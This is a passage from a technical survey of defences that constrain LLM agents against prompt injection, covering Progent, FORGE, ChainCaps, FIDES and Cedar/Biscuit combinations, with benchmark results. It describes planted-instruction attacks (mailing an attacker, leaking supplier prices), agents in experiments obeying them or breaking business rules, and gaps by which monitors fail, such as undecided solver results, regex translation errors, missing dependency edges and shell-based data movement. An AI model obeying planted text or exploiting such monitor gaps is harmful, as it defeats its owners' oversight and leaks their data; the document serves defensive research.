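Trails, an open-source framework for building agents, comes closest because it includes both Cedar and Biscuit. Trails' *Cedar as policy engine* (2026) has Cedar decide each request. *Biscuit tokens for capability authorization* (2026) first made Biscuit the default token, but an update limited Biscuit to delegation below another kind of token, called ACT. The request-handling steps in *Architecture* include verifying the ACT token and running Cedar, but no separate step for Biscuit's checks. A developer would have to confirm that a restriction in a Biscuit token affects the request.

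OpenFirma requires both a token and a Cedar policy to allow each call. OpenFirma's *The enforcement pipeline* specifies PASETO tokens. Unlike Biscuit tokens, these have no built-in way for a holder to narrow them. One of OpenFirma's example policies shows why a monitor should refuse calls that cause Cedar errors. The policy is meant to forbid payments above 100,000 by reading `context.params.amount`, but the documentation defines `params` as a string. Reading a field from a string is an error, so Cedar would skip the forbid policy unless its validator had already rejected it.

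Hexgate combines Biscuit with its own policy format instead of Cedar. Weaver's *Capability token format* chooses Biscuit and describes policy languages such as Cedar as "Complementary inside verifier, not a token", which is the same division of labour.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Prakash measured 0.745 milliseconds to verify a Biscuit token with five delegations in Rust on a fast laptop, and Zagidulin and Caballero report that simple Cedar decisions take less than a millisecond. But Trails rejects any Biscuit token that takes more than one millisecond to verify, which leaves little margin for long delegation chains.

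Prakash's security tests are weaker evidence that Cedar and Biscuit are secure together. AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each, and none involved Cedar. The most likely faults in a combined system are in the code that gives Biscuit and Cedar their descriptions of each call. Finding them would take tests in which those descriptions could disagree.

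## Progent: a policy that changes during the task

The owner of the bookkeeping agent could write down every limit before the agent started, but this isn't possible for many tasks. Suppose the owner asks an assistant to read alice's latest email and post the payment schedule on Slack, a workplace messaging service, in the channel she names. Until the agent opens the email, only alice knows which channel it will need. A policy written beforehand must either allow every channel, which is more than the task requires, or allow a guessed channel and perhaps block the work. Updating the policy after the agent has read the email would solve this, but an attacker may have written some of that email, and a model that uses it to update the policy also reads the attacker's text.

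In Progent, a language model can propose such updates, but the SMT solver Z3 determines whether they add authority. Updates that only narrow the policy apply at once, and those that permit anything new need approval.

### Rules and the order of evaluation

A Progent rule names one tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. In simplified notation, the assistant's first policy might be:

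```
allow  read_email  when { sender == "alice" }
forbid read_email  when { subject match "payroll" }
allow  post_slack  when { channel in ["accounts", "suppliers"] }
```

A condition can compare values, check whether a value is in a list, match a value against a regular expression or measure the length of a list. Rules can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Progent stores the rules as JSON Schema, so ordinary validation software can check a call against them. Language models also already write this kind of format well.

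When the agent requests a call, Progent looks up the rules for that tool and applies them in this order:

1. If any forbid rule matches the arguments, it refuses the call.
2. Otherwise, if any allow rule matches, it releases the call.
3. If no rule matches, it refuses the call.

An email from alice with the subject "June payroll" matches both rules for `read_email`, so Progent refuses to open it. The policy has no rule for `send_email`, so the agent can't send any mail. Cedar's decision rule gives the same result. An earlier version of Progent gave each rule a priority number, and a high-priority allow rule could override a lower-priority forbid rule.

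Each rule also has a fallback for refused calls, which can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message in place of the tool's result. By default, it returns a message that explains the refusal and suggests trying other tools or arguments, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

Progent also includes two checks for people who write rules by hand. One finds type errors, such as a condition that treats a single number as a list. The other uses Z3 to find pairs of rules for the same tool that can match the same call, and prompts the rules' author to check whether the overlap is intentional.

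### The update loop

A language model, which need not be the one that runs the agent, writes and updates the policy:

1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy. It hasn't read any outside data yet, so planted text can't influence this step.
2. The agent requests a call, and Progent checks it against the current policy.
3. If the call goes ahead, Progent asks the policy model whether its result might make an update necessary. The model receives the user's request, the tools and the call, but not the result.
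4. If the answer is yes, the model receives the result and the current policy and writes a new policy.
5. Z3 compares the new policy with the current one.
6. Progent applies a narrowing immediately. It sends an expansion to an approver, which may be a person or a fixed setting, and keeps the current policy if the approver refuses.

Hiding the result in step 3 prevents text planted in it from influencing the decision to consider an update. This offers little protection when the agent reads an email to find out what to do next, because the correct decision is then to consider an update, and the model reads the planted text in step 4.

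### The question Z3 answers

Let `P` be the current policy and `P'` the proposed one. For a tool `t` with arguments `x`, let `a1`, `a2` and so on be the conditions of the allow rules, and `f1`, `f2` and so on those of the forbid rules. The order of evaluation then becomes a formula:

```
allowed_P(t, x)  =  (a1(x) or a2(x) or ...)  and not  (f1(x) or f2(x) or ...)
```

If a tool has no allow rules, the first bracket is false and so is the whole formula. The update is a narrowing, `A(P') ⊆ A(P)`, if and only if no tool `t` has arguments `x` that satisfy:

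```
allowed_P'(t, x)  and not  allowed_P(t, x)
```

Suppose alice's email names the accounts channel, and the policy model proposes to allow only that one. For `post_slack`, Z3 has to solve:

```
channel = "accounts"
and not (channel = "accounts" or channel = "suppliers")
```

No channel satisfies both lines, so the update is a narrowing. Here is how the comparison comes out for that email and two others:

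| Text in the email | Proposed change | Call that only the new policy permits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| alice asks for the accounts channel | Allow only `accounts` | None | Narrowing, applied at once |
| alice asks for the board channel | Replace `suppliers` with `board` | A post to `board` | Expansion, needs approval |
| Planted text asks for a copy to mallory | Add `allow send_email when { to == "mallory" }` | A mail to mallory | Expansion, needs approval |

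Z3 can establish only that an update is safe to apply without approval. It can't distinguish the genuine request for the board channel from the bogus request to mail mallory. Both updates permit a new call, so both go to the approver.

### When the solver can't decide

Z3 returns one of three results. "Sat" means it found a call that only the new policy permits, "unsat" means it proved no such call exists, and "unknown" means it stopped without an answer, for example because it reached a time limit. Regular expressions are a likely cause of "unknown".

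Only "unsat" proves that an update narrows the policy, so after "unknown" or a crash the monitor should keep the old policy and treat the update as an expansion. Code that asks for approval only on "sat" and otherwise applies the update lets every undecided update through. An attacker could exploit this by planting text that gets the model to write a pattern too complicated for Z3 to handle in time. For an undecided update, the approver has no example of a newly permitted call to look at, so refusal is the sensible default.

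The formula also has to mean the same as the rule the monitor enforces. In JSON Schema, a pattern matches if it occurs anywhere in the text, unless it is anchored to the start and end. The pattern `alice@firm\.example` also matches `alice@firm.example.attacker.net`. If the software translated this pattern for Z3 as a match on the whole address, Z3 could wrongly conclude that an update narrows the policy the monitor enforces. Cedar's developers proved their translation correct to rule out such errors.

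### What monotonic confinement guarantees

Progent's developers call their guarantee monotonic confinement: between approved expansions, the permitted set can shrink or stay the same but can't grow. If the policies during a task are `P0`, `P1` and so on, and nobody approves an expansion between steps `i` and `j`, then `A(Pj) ⊆ A(Pi)`. This follows from the induction for any chain of narrowings. Here is a task with one approved expansion, marked `=>`:

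```
P0  ->  P1  ->  P2  =>  P3  ->  P4

A(P2) ⊆ A(P1) ⊆ A(P0)
A(P4) ⊆ A(P3)
```

The guarantee doesn't keep `P3` within the limits of `P0`. Once someone approves `P3`, it becomes the new limit, even if it permits far more than `P0`. A single update can also contain several new permissions. If the model proposes permissions for the board channel and for mail to mallory together, a hurried user may notice only the first and approve both.

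The guarantee does not cover the first policy. If the model allowed mail to anyone at the start, allowing mail to mallory later never counts as an expansion. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026), which classifies 22 defences by the source of their guarantees, therefore gives Progent two ratings. The check on individual calls is rated as an ordinary rule-based filter, which is only as good as its rules. The limit on updates gets a higher rating because it rests on a property that a solver can decide.

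Narrowing can also harm the user. Planted text might persuade the model to remove the accounts channel from the policy. Z3 would correctly classify the update as a narrowing, and the agent could not post the schedule until someone approved restoring the channel. An attacker can therefore stop the work but cannot add authority. A user who must repeatedly restore permissions may also start approving requests without reading them.

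### Whether planted text can loosen the policy

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) argues that Progent's update step is a weak point. An attacker has to influence two prompts, the one that asks whether to update the policy and the one that writes the update. But the defence depends on a language model ignoring malicious instructions in a tool's result, and if the model fails to ignore them, it may relax the policy. The paper recommends that a separate model, isolated from the agent's own, evaluate updates.

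Their criticism applies to the version they describe, Progent's original 2025 design. That version used Z3 only to warn policy authors about overlapping rules, and an update took effect even if it widened the policy. The later revision of the Progent paper, which reports a 1.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, added the solver check on updates. With this check, the model can still follow the planted text and propose an update that allows mail to mallory, but the update has no effect until someone approves it.

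The check seems to answer the criticism better than a separate model would, since planted text can't manipulate a solver. A separate model might still help by advising on expansions, where someone has to judge whether alice really asked for the board channel. The criticism still applies where software approves expansions automatically, because the only protection is the policy model's resistance to planted text.

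### Why the generic policy is not a ceiling

Progent divides its rules into a generic policy, which a developer or user writes and which is meant to hold for every task, and a task policy, which the language model writes. Updates change only the task policy, so the generic policy might seem to limit what any update can permit, even one that a careless user approves.

That is true only of its prohibitions. In the algorithm that combines the two sets, the task policy can still allow a call that the generic policy doesn't mention. Suppose the policies contain these rules for payments:

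```
generic:  allow pay_supplier when { payee in ["northgate", "harbour"] }
task:     allow pay_supplier when { payee == "mallory" }
```

The owner may have meant the generic rule as a complete list of payees. But a payment to mallory matches no generic rule, so the task policy decides, and Progent releases the payment. To make the list a limit, the owner has to write it as a prohibition:

```
generic:  forbid pay_supplier when { not (payee in ["northgate", "harbour"]) }
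```

Now Progent refuses the payment whatever the task policy contains. No update can permit a call that the generic policy forbids, but the generic policy places no limit on other calls. As with other block-lists, the owner has to write a prohibition for every tool that an agent must never use, and a tool that a server adds next month won't have one.

Zhang and Zhang's system, by contrast, intersects each proposal with a fixed ceiling, so anything the ceiling omits stays forbidden. A developer could get the same effect with Progent's rules by evaluating the generic policy `G` and the task policy `T` separately and releasing a call only if both allow it. The permitted set would then be `A(G) ∩ A(T)`. This would require changing how Progent combines its rules, and the generic policy would have to allow everything that any task might need.

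If a system merges the generic and task rules before applying them, the solver has to compare the merged rules, just as a Cedar comparison needs complete policy sets. Otherwise, if the generic policy allows posts to every channel, the solver could miss an update that allows posts to `board` by deleting the task rule against them.

### The main experiments

Progent's developers tested it on AgentDojo's simulated tasks and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), with OpenAI's GPT-4o both running the agents and writing the policies. Like AgentDojo, ASB plants instructions in the data the agent reads, but it also adds a malicious tool to the agent's list and counts an attack as successful if the agent calls that tool. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, give the figures for utility:

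| Measure | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without attacks | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | 54.0% | 61.3% |
| Attack success on ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

As with KAIROS, the agents completed more tasks under attack with the defence than without it, probably because blocked agents often returned to the user's task. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Rules the developers wrote by hand reduced attack success on ASB to 0%. This is easy to achieve on ASB because the attacker's goal is always to get the agent to call the malicious tool, and a policy that allows only the legitimate tools blocks every such call.

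The developers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because these attacks stay within what the policy has to permit. They also corrected the results of one Slack attack by hand, because the benchmark counted a call as successful even when Progent had blocked it. Both changes seem reasonable, but they make the 1.0% hard to compare with results from the unmodified benchmark.

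In all these runs, software approved every expansion. The generic policies also had no list of trusted recipients and no limits on sensitive tools. The developers chose these settings to simulate a careless user, which makes the low attack success rates more impressive as a test of the whole system. But Progent applied narrowings and expansions alike, so the solver's verdict didn't affect which policy took effect. The main figures therefore measure how well GPT-4o writes and updates policies while reading an attacker's text, and don't test monotonic confinement.

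The same is true of the developers' tests against attackers who know about Progent. The first attack used an instruction to allow all tools if the model was handling a policy update. The second added a reminder to permit whatever the planted instruction needed. The third used a program called AgentVigil to search automatically for effective wording. Attack success rose only slightly, although software again approved every expansion. GPT-4o resisted these three attacks, but more persuasive wording might succeed, and with automatic approval nothing else would stop it.

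Attack success stayed below 5% with every model the developers tried as Progent's policy writer. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, was much harder to mislead than GPT-4o even without Progent, which reduced attack success against it from 6.8% to 0.5%. To test Progent with existing agent software, the developers moved AgentDojo's tools to MCP servers and connected Progent to LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands. Attack success was around 1% with each. For OpenHands they ran Progent as a proxy, which requires no change to the agent but doesn't cover tools built into it.

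### Four ways to handle expansions

The developers compared the automatic approval of the main experiments with three other settings on AgentDojo:

| Setting | First policy | Narrowings | Expansions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Accepted | None | None | Well below no defence, but higher than with auto-approve |
| Auto-deny | Accepted | Applied | Refused | Lowest of the three automatic settings |
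| Auto-approve | Accepted | Applied | Applied | 1.0% |
| Manual | Reviewed by a person | Applied | Reviewed by a person | 0% |

Auto-approve did better than the fixed policy on both security and utility. The gain in utility is unsurprising, because some tasks need permissions that the first policy lacks. The gain in security must come from updates that narrowed the policy, which removed more dangerous permissions than the expansions added. The first policy has to be broad when the model doesn't yet know which channel or payee the task involves, and later updates can narrow it.

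The guarantee covers the whole task only under auto-deny, where nobody approves an expansion and the permitted set therefore never exceeds the one in the first policy. If the monitor works correctly, any successful attack in this setting must use calls that the first policy already allowed. The drawback is that the agent can't complete tasks that need an expansion, such as alice's request for the board channel.

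The 0% under manual review depends on the developers' favourable assumption that the user has strong security awareness and would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients or add an attacker's address to a list. The reviewer also read the first policy and could delete individual rules from it. The result shows that a careful person who reads everything can recognise the attacks in AgentDojo, but it is weak evidence of how a busy user would handle the tenth request of the day.

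Such requests should be fairly rare. Only 6% of the updates in the experiments were expansions, and Progent could apply the rest without asking. If a task involved ten updates, a user would get about three requests every five tasks. It would help to show the user the solver's example, such as "this would let the agent email mallory", alongside the new policy.

The 6% may be low because of the benchmark. Progent's developers say that the user's request clearly defines the goal in many AgentDojo tasks, so the first policy can cover most of what the agent needs. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks that they have to plan as they go. Without defences, GPT-4o completed around half the tasks under attack on both benchmarks. With defences, it still completed more than half of AgentDojo's tasks in most cases, but it completed far fewer of AgentDyn's under every defence tested. Attacks on AgentDyn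 rarely succeeded, largely because the defences blocked so much legitimate work. On tasks like these, a Progent user would probably have to choose between many more approval requests and many more failures.

### An independent test with a small model

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the AgentDojo experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both agent and policy writer. They combined the first eight user tasks in each of the banking, Slack and office suites with every planted attack, and ran the whole study three times. They also wrote an attack that presented the malicious action as a necessary and already authorised step, so that the policy model would permit it.

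| Average over the three suites | No defence | Progent | Progent, attack on the policy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent again stopped most attacks, even with a much weaker model writing the policies. The attack aimed at the policy model was less successful than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the result may be due as much to a weak attack as to Progent. No attack on the office suite succeeded even without a defence, so that suite can't be used for the comparison.

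The loss of utility was much larger than with GPT-4o. On Slack tasks, the share completed under attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8%, while on banking tasks it didn't change. A small model probably writes policies that leave out permissions the task needs. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because the policy model has to write the first policy and then consider an update after each tool call. The solver makes none of these extra calls, so an owner who writes the policy by hand and allows no updates avoids them.

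This test allowed updates that widened the policy, so, like the main experiments, it measures the policy model's judgement and not the guarantee. A direct test of the guarantee would give an attacker full control of the policy model's output, refuse every update that widens the policy, and check whether any call outside the first policy runs. No such call should run if the solver and its translation are correct.

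## FORGE and ChainCaps: policies that depend on what the agent has read

A Progent policy checks each call separately, but some leaks take two calls. Suppose Northgate Paper sends a new quote, and the owner asks the bookkeeping agent to compare it with the prices the company pays other suppliers, then ask Northgate for a delivery date. The grant must let the agent read the supplier price list and send mail to Northgate. The quote contains a planted instruction to include the other suppliers' prices in the reply. The agent reads the price list and mails the prices to Northgate. The grant permits both calls, so Northgate learns what its competitors charge.

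Stricter conditions on the arguments wouldn't reliably stop this. The model may round the prices or describe them in a sentence, so the text of the mail may not match anything in the price list. A grant over effects can specify that only alice may receive the price list. But to enforce that limit, the monitor has to determine whether a mail discloses the price list, which depends on what the agent read before writing it.

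*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) calls such a sequence "permission laundering". *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar et al., 2026) cites a test by Wu and colleagues, who confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agent applications. Of these, 302 required more than one tool. They designed the test to find multi-tool chains, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

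### FORGE's graph of events

FORGE is a monitor whose rules can refer to everything that led up to a call. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presented it as PCAS in February and was revised in October. FORGE is a compiler in that it takes an existing agent program and a policy, and adds the checks to the program.

FORGE stores a system's history as a graph. Each message, tool request and tool result is an event, and edges connect it to the earlier events it depends on. A model's output depends on every message in the history it received, and a tool's result depends on the request that started the tool. When one agent sends a message to another, the receiving agent's later outputs depend on that message, and through it on whatever the sender had read.

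Before each action, FORGE evaluates the policy on all the events that the action depends on, directly or through other events. A plain log wouldn't capture these dependencies. If each agent had its own log, a sub-agent could read the price list and send a summary to another agent, whose log wouldn't mention the price list. A single log for all agents would record the reading but not which later messages it influenced, so a rule based on that log might block mail from an agent that never received the prices.

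The policy language is a form of Datalog. In simplified notation, these rules cover the leak to Northgate:

```
tainted(E)      if  from_outsider(E)
tainted(E)      if  depends(E, D) and tainted(D)

has_secret(E)   if  from_secret_file(E)
has_secret(E)   if  depends(E, D) and has_secret(D)

deny(A)         if  mail_to_outsider(A) and tainted(A) and has_secret(A)
```

The rules that contain `depends` are recursive, so a label can pass along a chain of events of any length. Cedar cannot follow such a chain. FORGE combines allow and deny rules the same way Cedar does.

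### A vendor's document, step by step

Palumbo and colleagues explain their rules with an example about a vendor's document. Applied to Northgate's quote, the method gives these labels:

| Event | Depends directly on | Tainted | Has secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| `v0`: the owner's request | nothing | no | no |
| `v1`: the agent asks to read the quote | `v0` | no | no |
| `v2`: the quote, with the planted text | `v1` | yes (an outsider wrote it) | no |
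| `v3`: the agent asks to read the price list | `v0` to `v2` | yes (from `v2`) | no |
| `v4`: the price list | `v3` | yes (from `v3`) | yes (a secret file) |
| `v5`: the agent asks to mail Northgate | `v0` to `v4` | yes | yes |
| `v6`: sending the mail | `v5` | yes | yes |

FORGE evaluates `v6` before the mail leaves. The recipient is an outsider and both labels are present, so the deny rule matches and FORGE blocks the mail.

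Small changes to the sequence change the result. If the agent mails alice instead, the rule doesn't match, because alice works for the company. If it writes to Northgate before opening the price list, the mail is tainted but has no secret, so FORGE allows it. If it opens the price list and then asks Northgate only for a delivery date, FORGE refuses the mail even though it's harmless, because the graph records that the price list was in the model's context but can't show whether the model used it.

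### What the guarantee assumes

Given complete mediation and faithful observation, FORGE guarantees that no action the policy forbids takes effect, whatever the model does. Faithful observation means that the graph contains every event and dependency the policy needs.

To meet the first condition, FORGE wraps the functions that run tools in several agent frameworks, including LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit. It also wraps two common Python libraries for web requests, so it can check a tool that contacts a website directly. A permitted shell command can still start a program that uses none of these functions or libraries.

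Policies that depend on history require faithful observation of that history, which a monitor that checks each call alone doesn't need. FORGE delays each decision until its copy of the graph includes the action's history. But a framework function may start parallel tasks whose messages FORGE doesn't intercept, so a check made in the meantime may use an incomplete graph. Files could cause a similar gap. If an agent saves a copy of the price list in an ordinary folder and the graph doesn't link a later read of that copy to the original, the prices lose their label. A missing edge makes a deny rule fail silently, much as a missing attribute does in Cedar.

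### Attacks in the tests

The simplest experiment is close to the Northgate case. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini read a file about an outside company, containing planted text that said executives had authorised the agent to send secret merger plans to an auditor. With only a written instruction against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With each of three FORGE policies, it sent them in none of the five trials, and it completed a legitimate mailing task every time. The average run took 5.3 seconds without FORGE and between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds with it. Five trials are too few to establish a low failure rate, but the enforcement is deterministic once the labels are correct.

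The AgentDojo experiment was much larger, with 4,745 attacked runs and 485 ordinary ones for each configuration, all on GPT-4o. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies inside FORGE. One came from FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The other was their own. The agents in this table also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

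| Measure | Reminder only | With FIDES's policy | With FORGE's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 14.1% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tasks completed without attacks | 83.7% | 33.2% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 72.5% | 34.4% | 63.8% |
| Average time per run | 5.93 s | 10.18 s | 7.70 s |

The 0.9% is 43 runs, and it overstates the harm. In 33 of them, FORGE blocked every call the attacker wanted, but the benchmark still counted the attempt. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its written answer, which involves no tool call for FORGE to check.

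FIDES's policy blocks every consequential call once the agent's history contains untrusted text, while FORGE's own policy checks where each argument came from. Under FORGE's policy, an agent that has read an outsider's document may still mail alice if her address appears in the user's request or in the company's records. For effects such as deletion, the user must also have asked for that kind of effect.

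Sometimes a user describes a target instead of naming it, as in "delete the largest file". FORGE then works out the largest file from the folder listing and refuses to delete any other. With this rule alone, the agent could delete that file, list the folder again, and delete the next largest. A second rule therefore refuses the deletion if a different file was the largest in any listing in the history.

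With this protection, the agent completed 21 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks than with the reminder alone, losing about a quarter of those it could otherwise do. Progent lost only three points on the same benchmark, but its policy model could tailor the rules to each task. The added time is easier to accept, since the typical run took about 6% longer. The average rose by 30%, probably because some agents kept retrying blocked calls.

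All these attacks used one fixed wording. That matters less here than for a filter, because an attack's wording doesn't change what a Datalog rule permits. An attacker who knew the policy would instead look for harmful actions it permits. In the tests without the reminder, for example, three attacks booked an expensive hotel, because the user had asked for a hotel on the same dates and the policy didn't check the price. The policy would probably also permit the leak to Northgate, since the owner named Northgate as a recipient.

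### Business rules in the tests

Policies about history can also enforce ordinary procedures. τ²-Bench simulates customers who ask an airline or a shop for bookings, refunds and exchanges. Palumbo and colleagues ran all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times with each of three models, both with and without FORGE, for 1,968 trials in each condition. The agents' prompts included the written rules in both conditions. FORGE denied 93 calls in 68 of 600 airline trials, and 153 calls in 131 of 1,368 retail trials. The denied calls included attempts to cancel ineligible reservations and to change an order without the customer's confirmation.

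The next table counts each combination of a task and a model once and gives the share of trials completed:

| Combinations | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, FORGE denied at least one call (33) | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline, no denials (117) | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Retail, FORGE denied at least one call (72) | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retail, no denials (270) | 89.5% | 88.8% |

Over all tasks, this is a rise from about 75% to 81% for the airline and from 86% to 87% for the shop. The benchmark mostly scores the final state of the database, so it misses some violations. Without FORGE, agents looked up products before identifying the customer in 17 retail trials, and 13 of those received full marks.

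The February version of the paper reported a much larger effect, with compliance rising from 48% to 93%. Those figures are shares of trials completed correctly, which is not the same as compliance, and they came from six tasks chosen to provoke violations, with 90 trials in each group. With enforcement, no violation took effect, and the six remaining failures were the model's own mistakes. The October results are a better guide to what an ordinary customer service agent would gain.

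Another experiment used MALADE, a system of five agents that investigates the side effects of drugs. Only one agent may query the US Food and Drug Administration's database, and it must get approval first. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 queries without approval. In another 15 trials, FORGE blocked every such query. All 30 trials reached the correct conclusion, and the average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE. However, FORGE's message told the agent to keep requesting approval until it was granted, so the experiment shows that agents can follow a required procedure, but an agent under an attacker's control could follow it too.

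### Whether a growing history only narrows

The policy text stays the same during a task, but the permitted set can change with the history. Write `H(v)` for the events that event `v` depends on, and `A(P, v)` for the actions that policy `P` permits at that point. Suppose a later event `w` depends on `v`. If the deny rules only require labels to be present, and the allow rules ignore the history, the permitted set can't grow:

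1. Everything that `v` depends on, `w` depends on as well, so `H(v) ⊆ H(w)`.
2. Each label that the rules derive from `H(v)` also follows from `H(w)`.
3. Any action that a rule denies at `v` is therefore still denied at `w`, so `A(P, w) ⊆ A(P, v)`.

Once the agent has read the quote and the price list, it can't regain the ability to mail outsiders by waiting or by passing the work through another agent. An agent that received neither document keeps its permissions, because its events don't depend on either document.

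Approvals work the other way. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, a client asks an agent for results from an unreleased product, and the policy denies the answer if no vice-president has approved it. Because the condition is negated, adding a fact (the approval) makes it false and lets the agent send an answer it couldn't send before.

Some rules both remove and restore permissions. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a policy for a coding agent that blocks `git push`, the command that publishes code, until security scans have passed. Each new edit removes the permission to push, and passing the scans after the edit restores it. The agent can't get around the policy by running the scans first and editing afterwards, because a scan counts only for edits that it depends on.

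This kind of expansion is safe only if the agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers one particular action. The airline policy accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the customer's earlier messages and doesn't tie it to one reservation, so a "yes" about one booking could let the agent cancel another.

An owner could also require every call to pass both FORGE and a separate root grant. An approval could then restore only what the root grant permits, by the intersection argument for monitors in series. With Cedar, the monitor could compute the two labels from the graph and pass them in the request's context, and a solver could still compare the Cedar policies. Both arrangements are supported only by argument. FORGE's own rules are recursive, so an owner who edits them can't count on a proof that the change only narrows the policy.

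### When a label is a guess

A rule can be exact even when the facts it uses are uncertain. In another deployment, Palumbo and colleagues gave a personal assistant one agent for private matters and another for the user's manager. When the manager's agent asked whether the user was free, the private agent's draft answer mentioned doctor's appointments. Under a FORGE rule, a language model checked whether the draft gave personal reasons for the user's being busy. FORGE blocked that draft and accepted a version that gave only times. If the model had missed the appointments, FORGE would have released the first draft.

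*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how checking messages one at a time can miss a likely policy violation. In its example, a policy forbids an outside call that depends on any message about a certain company. The call depends on two messages, and a classifier gives one a 45% chance of being about the company and the other a 25% chance. With a cut-off of 50% for each message, both pass and the call goes ahead. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one message is about the company is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. If they aren't, it could be as high as 70%.

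The method computes an upper bound that holds however the errors are related, and blocks the call if the bound is too high. It assumes that attackers can't affect how often the classifier errs, which is doubtful in prompt injection because the attacker usually writes the text being classified.

### ChainCaps: budgets on data

ChainCaps, which Jiang and colleagues presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, attaches permissions to the data. A proxy between the agent and its MCP servers gives every value a budget, meaning the set of destinations that the value may still reach. A destination can be the user's screen, a folder or a mail address. The operator writes a file called a manifest, which sets a starting budget for each source and an upper limit `Pass(t)` on the output of each tool `t`. When a tool turns the values `x1` to `xk` into a new value `y`, the proxy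 intersects the budgets:

```
B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x1) ∩ ... ∩ B(xk)
```

In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent combines a salary spreadsheet with industry figures from the web and mails the summary to a distribution list. The budgets might be as follows, if the summarising tool adds no limit of its own:

| Value | Budget |
|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | screen, mail to alice |
| Industry figures | screen, mail to anyone |
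| Summary of both | screen, mail to alice |

The proxy lets the agent display the summary or mail it to alice but blocks the mail to the list. If the industry figures had come from a report that only bob may receive by mail, the intersection would contain only the screen, so the agent could not mail the summary to alice or bob.

Jiang and colleagues prove that no chain of tools can add a destination to a value's budget. The proof uses the same induction as the one for a chain of grants, with values in place of agents. The proxy allows a call only if the destination is in the budget of every value from which the arguments were derived, so each source's original budget must have included that destination.

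The model is the difficult step because the proxy can't tell which texts in its context influenced a sentence. The proxy therefore intersects the budgets of all of them. After reading the salary spreadsheet, the agent can't mail the distribution list, even about something unrelated. This rule caused false alarms in 45% of cases on a set of difficult but legitimate tasks. Starting a new session for each task reduced that to 20%. A new session restores the full budgets, so it's safe only if the model's old conversation is also cleared.

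The operator can also issue a signed token that lifts a restriction once. The token is tied to one request and to the history of the data involved, which makes it much narrower than the airline policy's confirmation.

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones, with five models and three runs of each task. Attacks succeeded between 25.2% and 67.8% of the time without the proxy, depending on the model, and between 0% and 4.8% with it. The models still completed at least 96% of the ordinary tasks. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call. Most of the attacks that still succeeded wrote a script to run later or moved data through shell commands, where the proxy couldn't track it.

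These results depend heavily on the manifests. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack, and those written with a checklist blocked 90.9%. Naive manifests blocked 27.3%, and agents using them completed half the ordinary tasks. Operators who rely on tool descriptions will probably write flawed manifests too, because the descriptions are sometimes wrong.

### Keeping one document from restricting everything

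FORGE's deny rule and ChainCaps both become restrictive once the model has read something sensitive or untrusted. FIDES avoids part of this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. When a tool returns such text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. For example, to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planning model passes the variable to an isolated second model that has no tools, then passes the result, also stored in a variable, to the messaging tool. Text planted in an email can spoil the summary but can't influence which tool runs or who receives the message.

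For some tasks, the planning model must learn something from the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, and a policy can accept that answer because a single bit can't carry instructions. Confidentiality labels in FIDES are sets of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text made from both.

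ChainCaps extends this intersection from readers to destinations of any kind. Jiang and colleagues report that ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of recorded GPT-5.1 runs in the attack tests, compared with 16.1% for their stand-in for FIDES. The stand-in gave each value a single label instead of a set of readers, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself.

The 33.2% in FORGE's AgentDojo results also underestimates FIDES, because FORGE ran FIDES's policy without hiding text in variables. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and the policy in force. It completed 41% to 59% of ordinary tasks, depending on the suite, and they counted no successful attacks. Without the policy, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the model from opening the variables and acting on the text inside.

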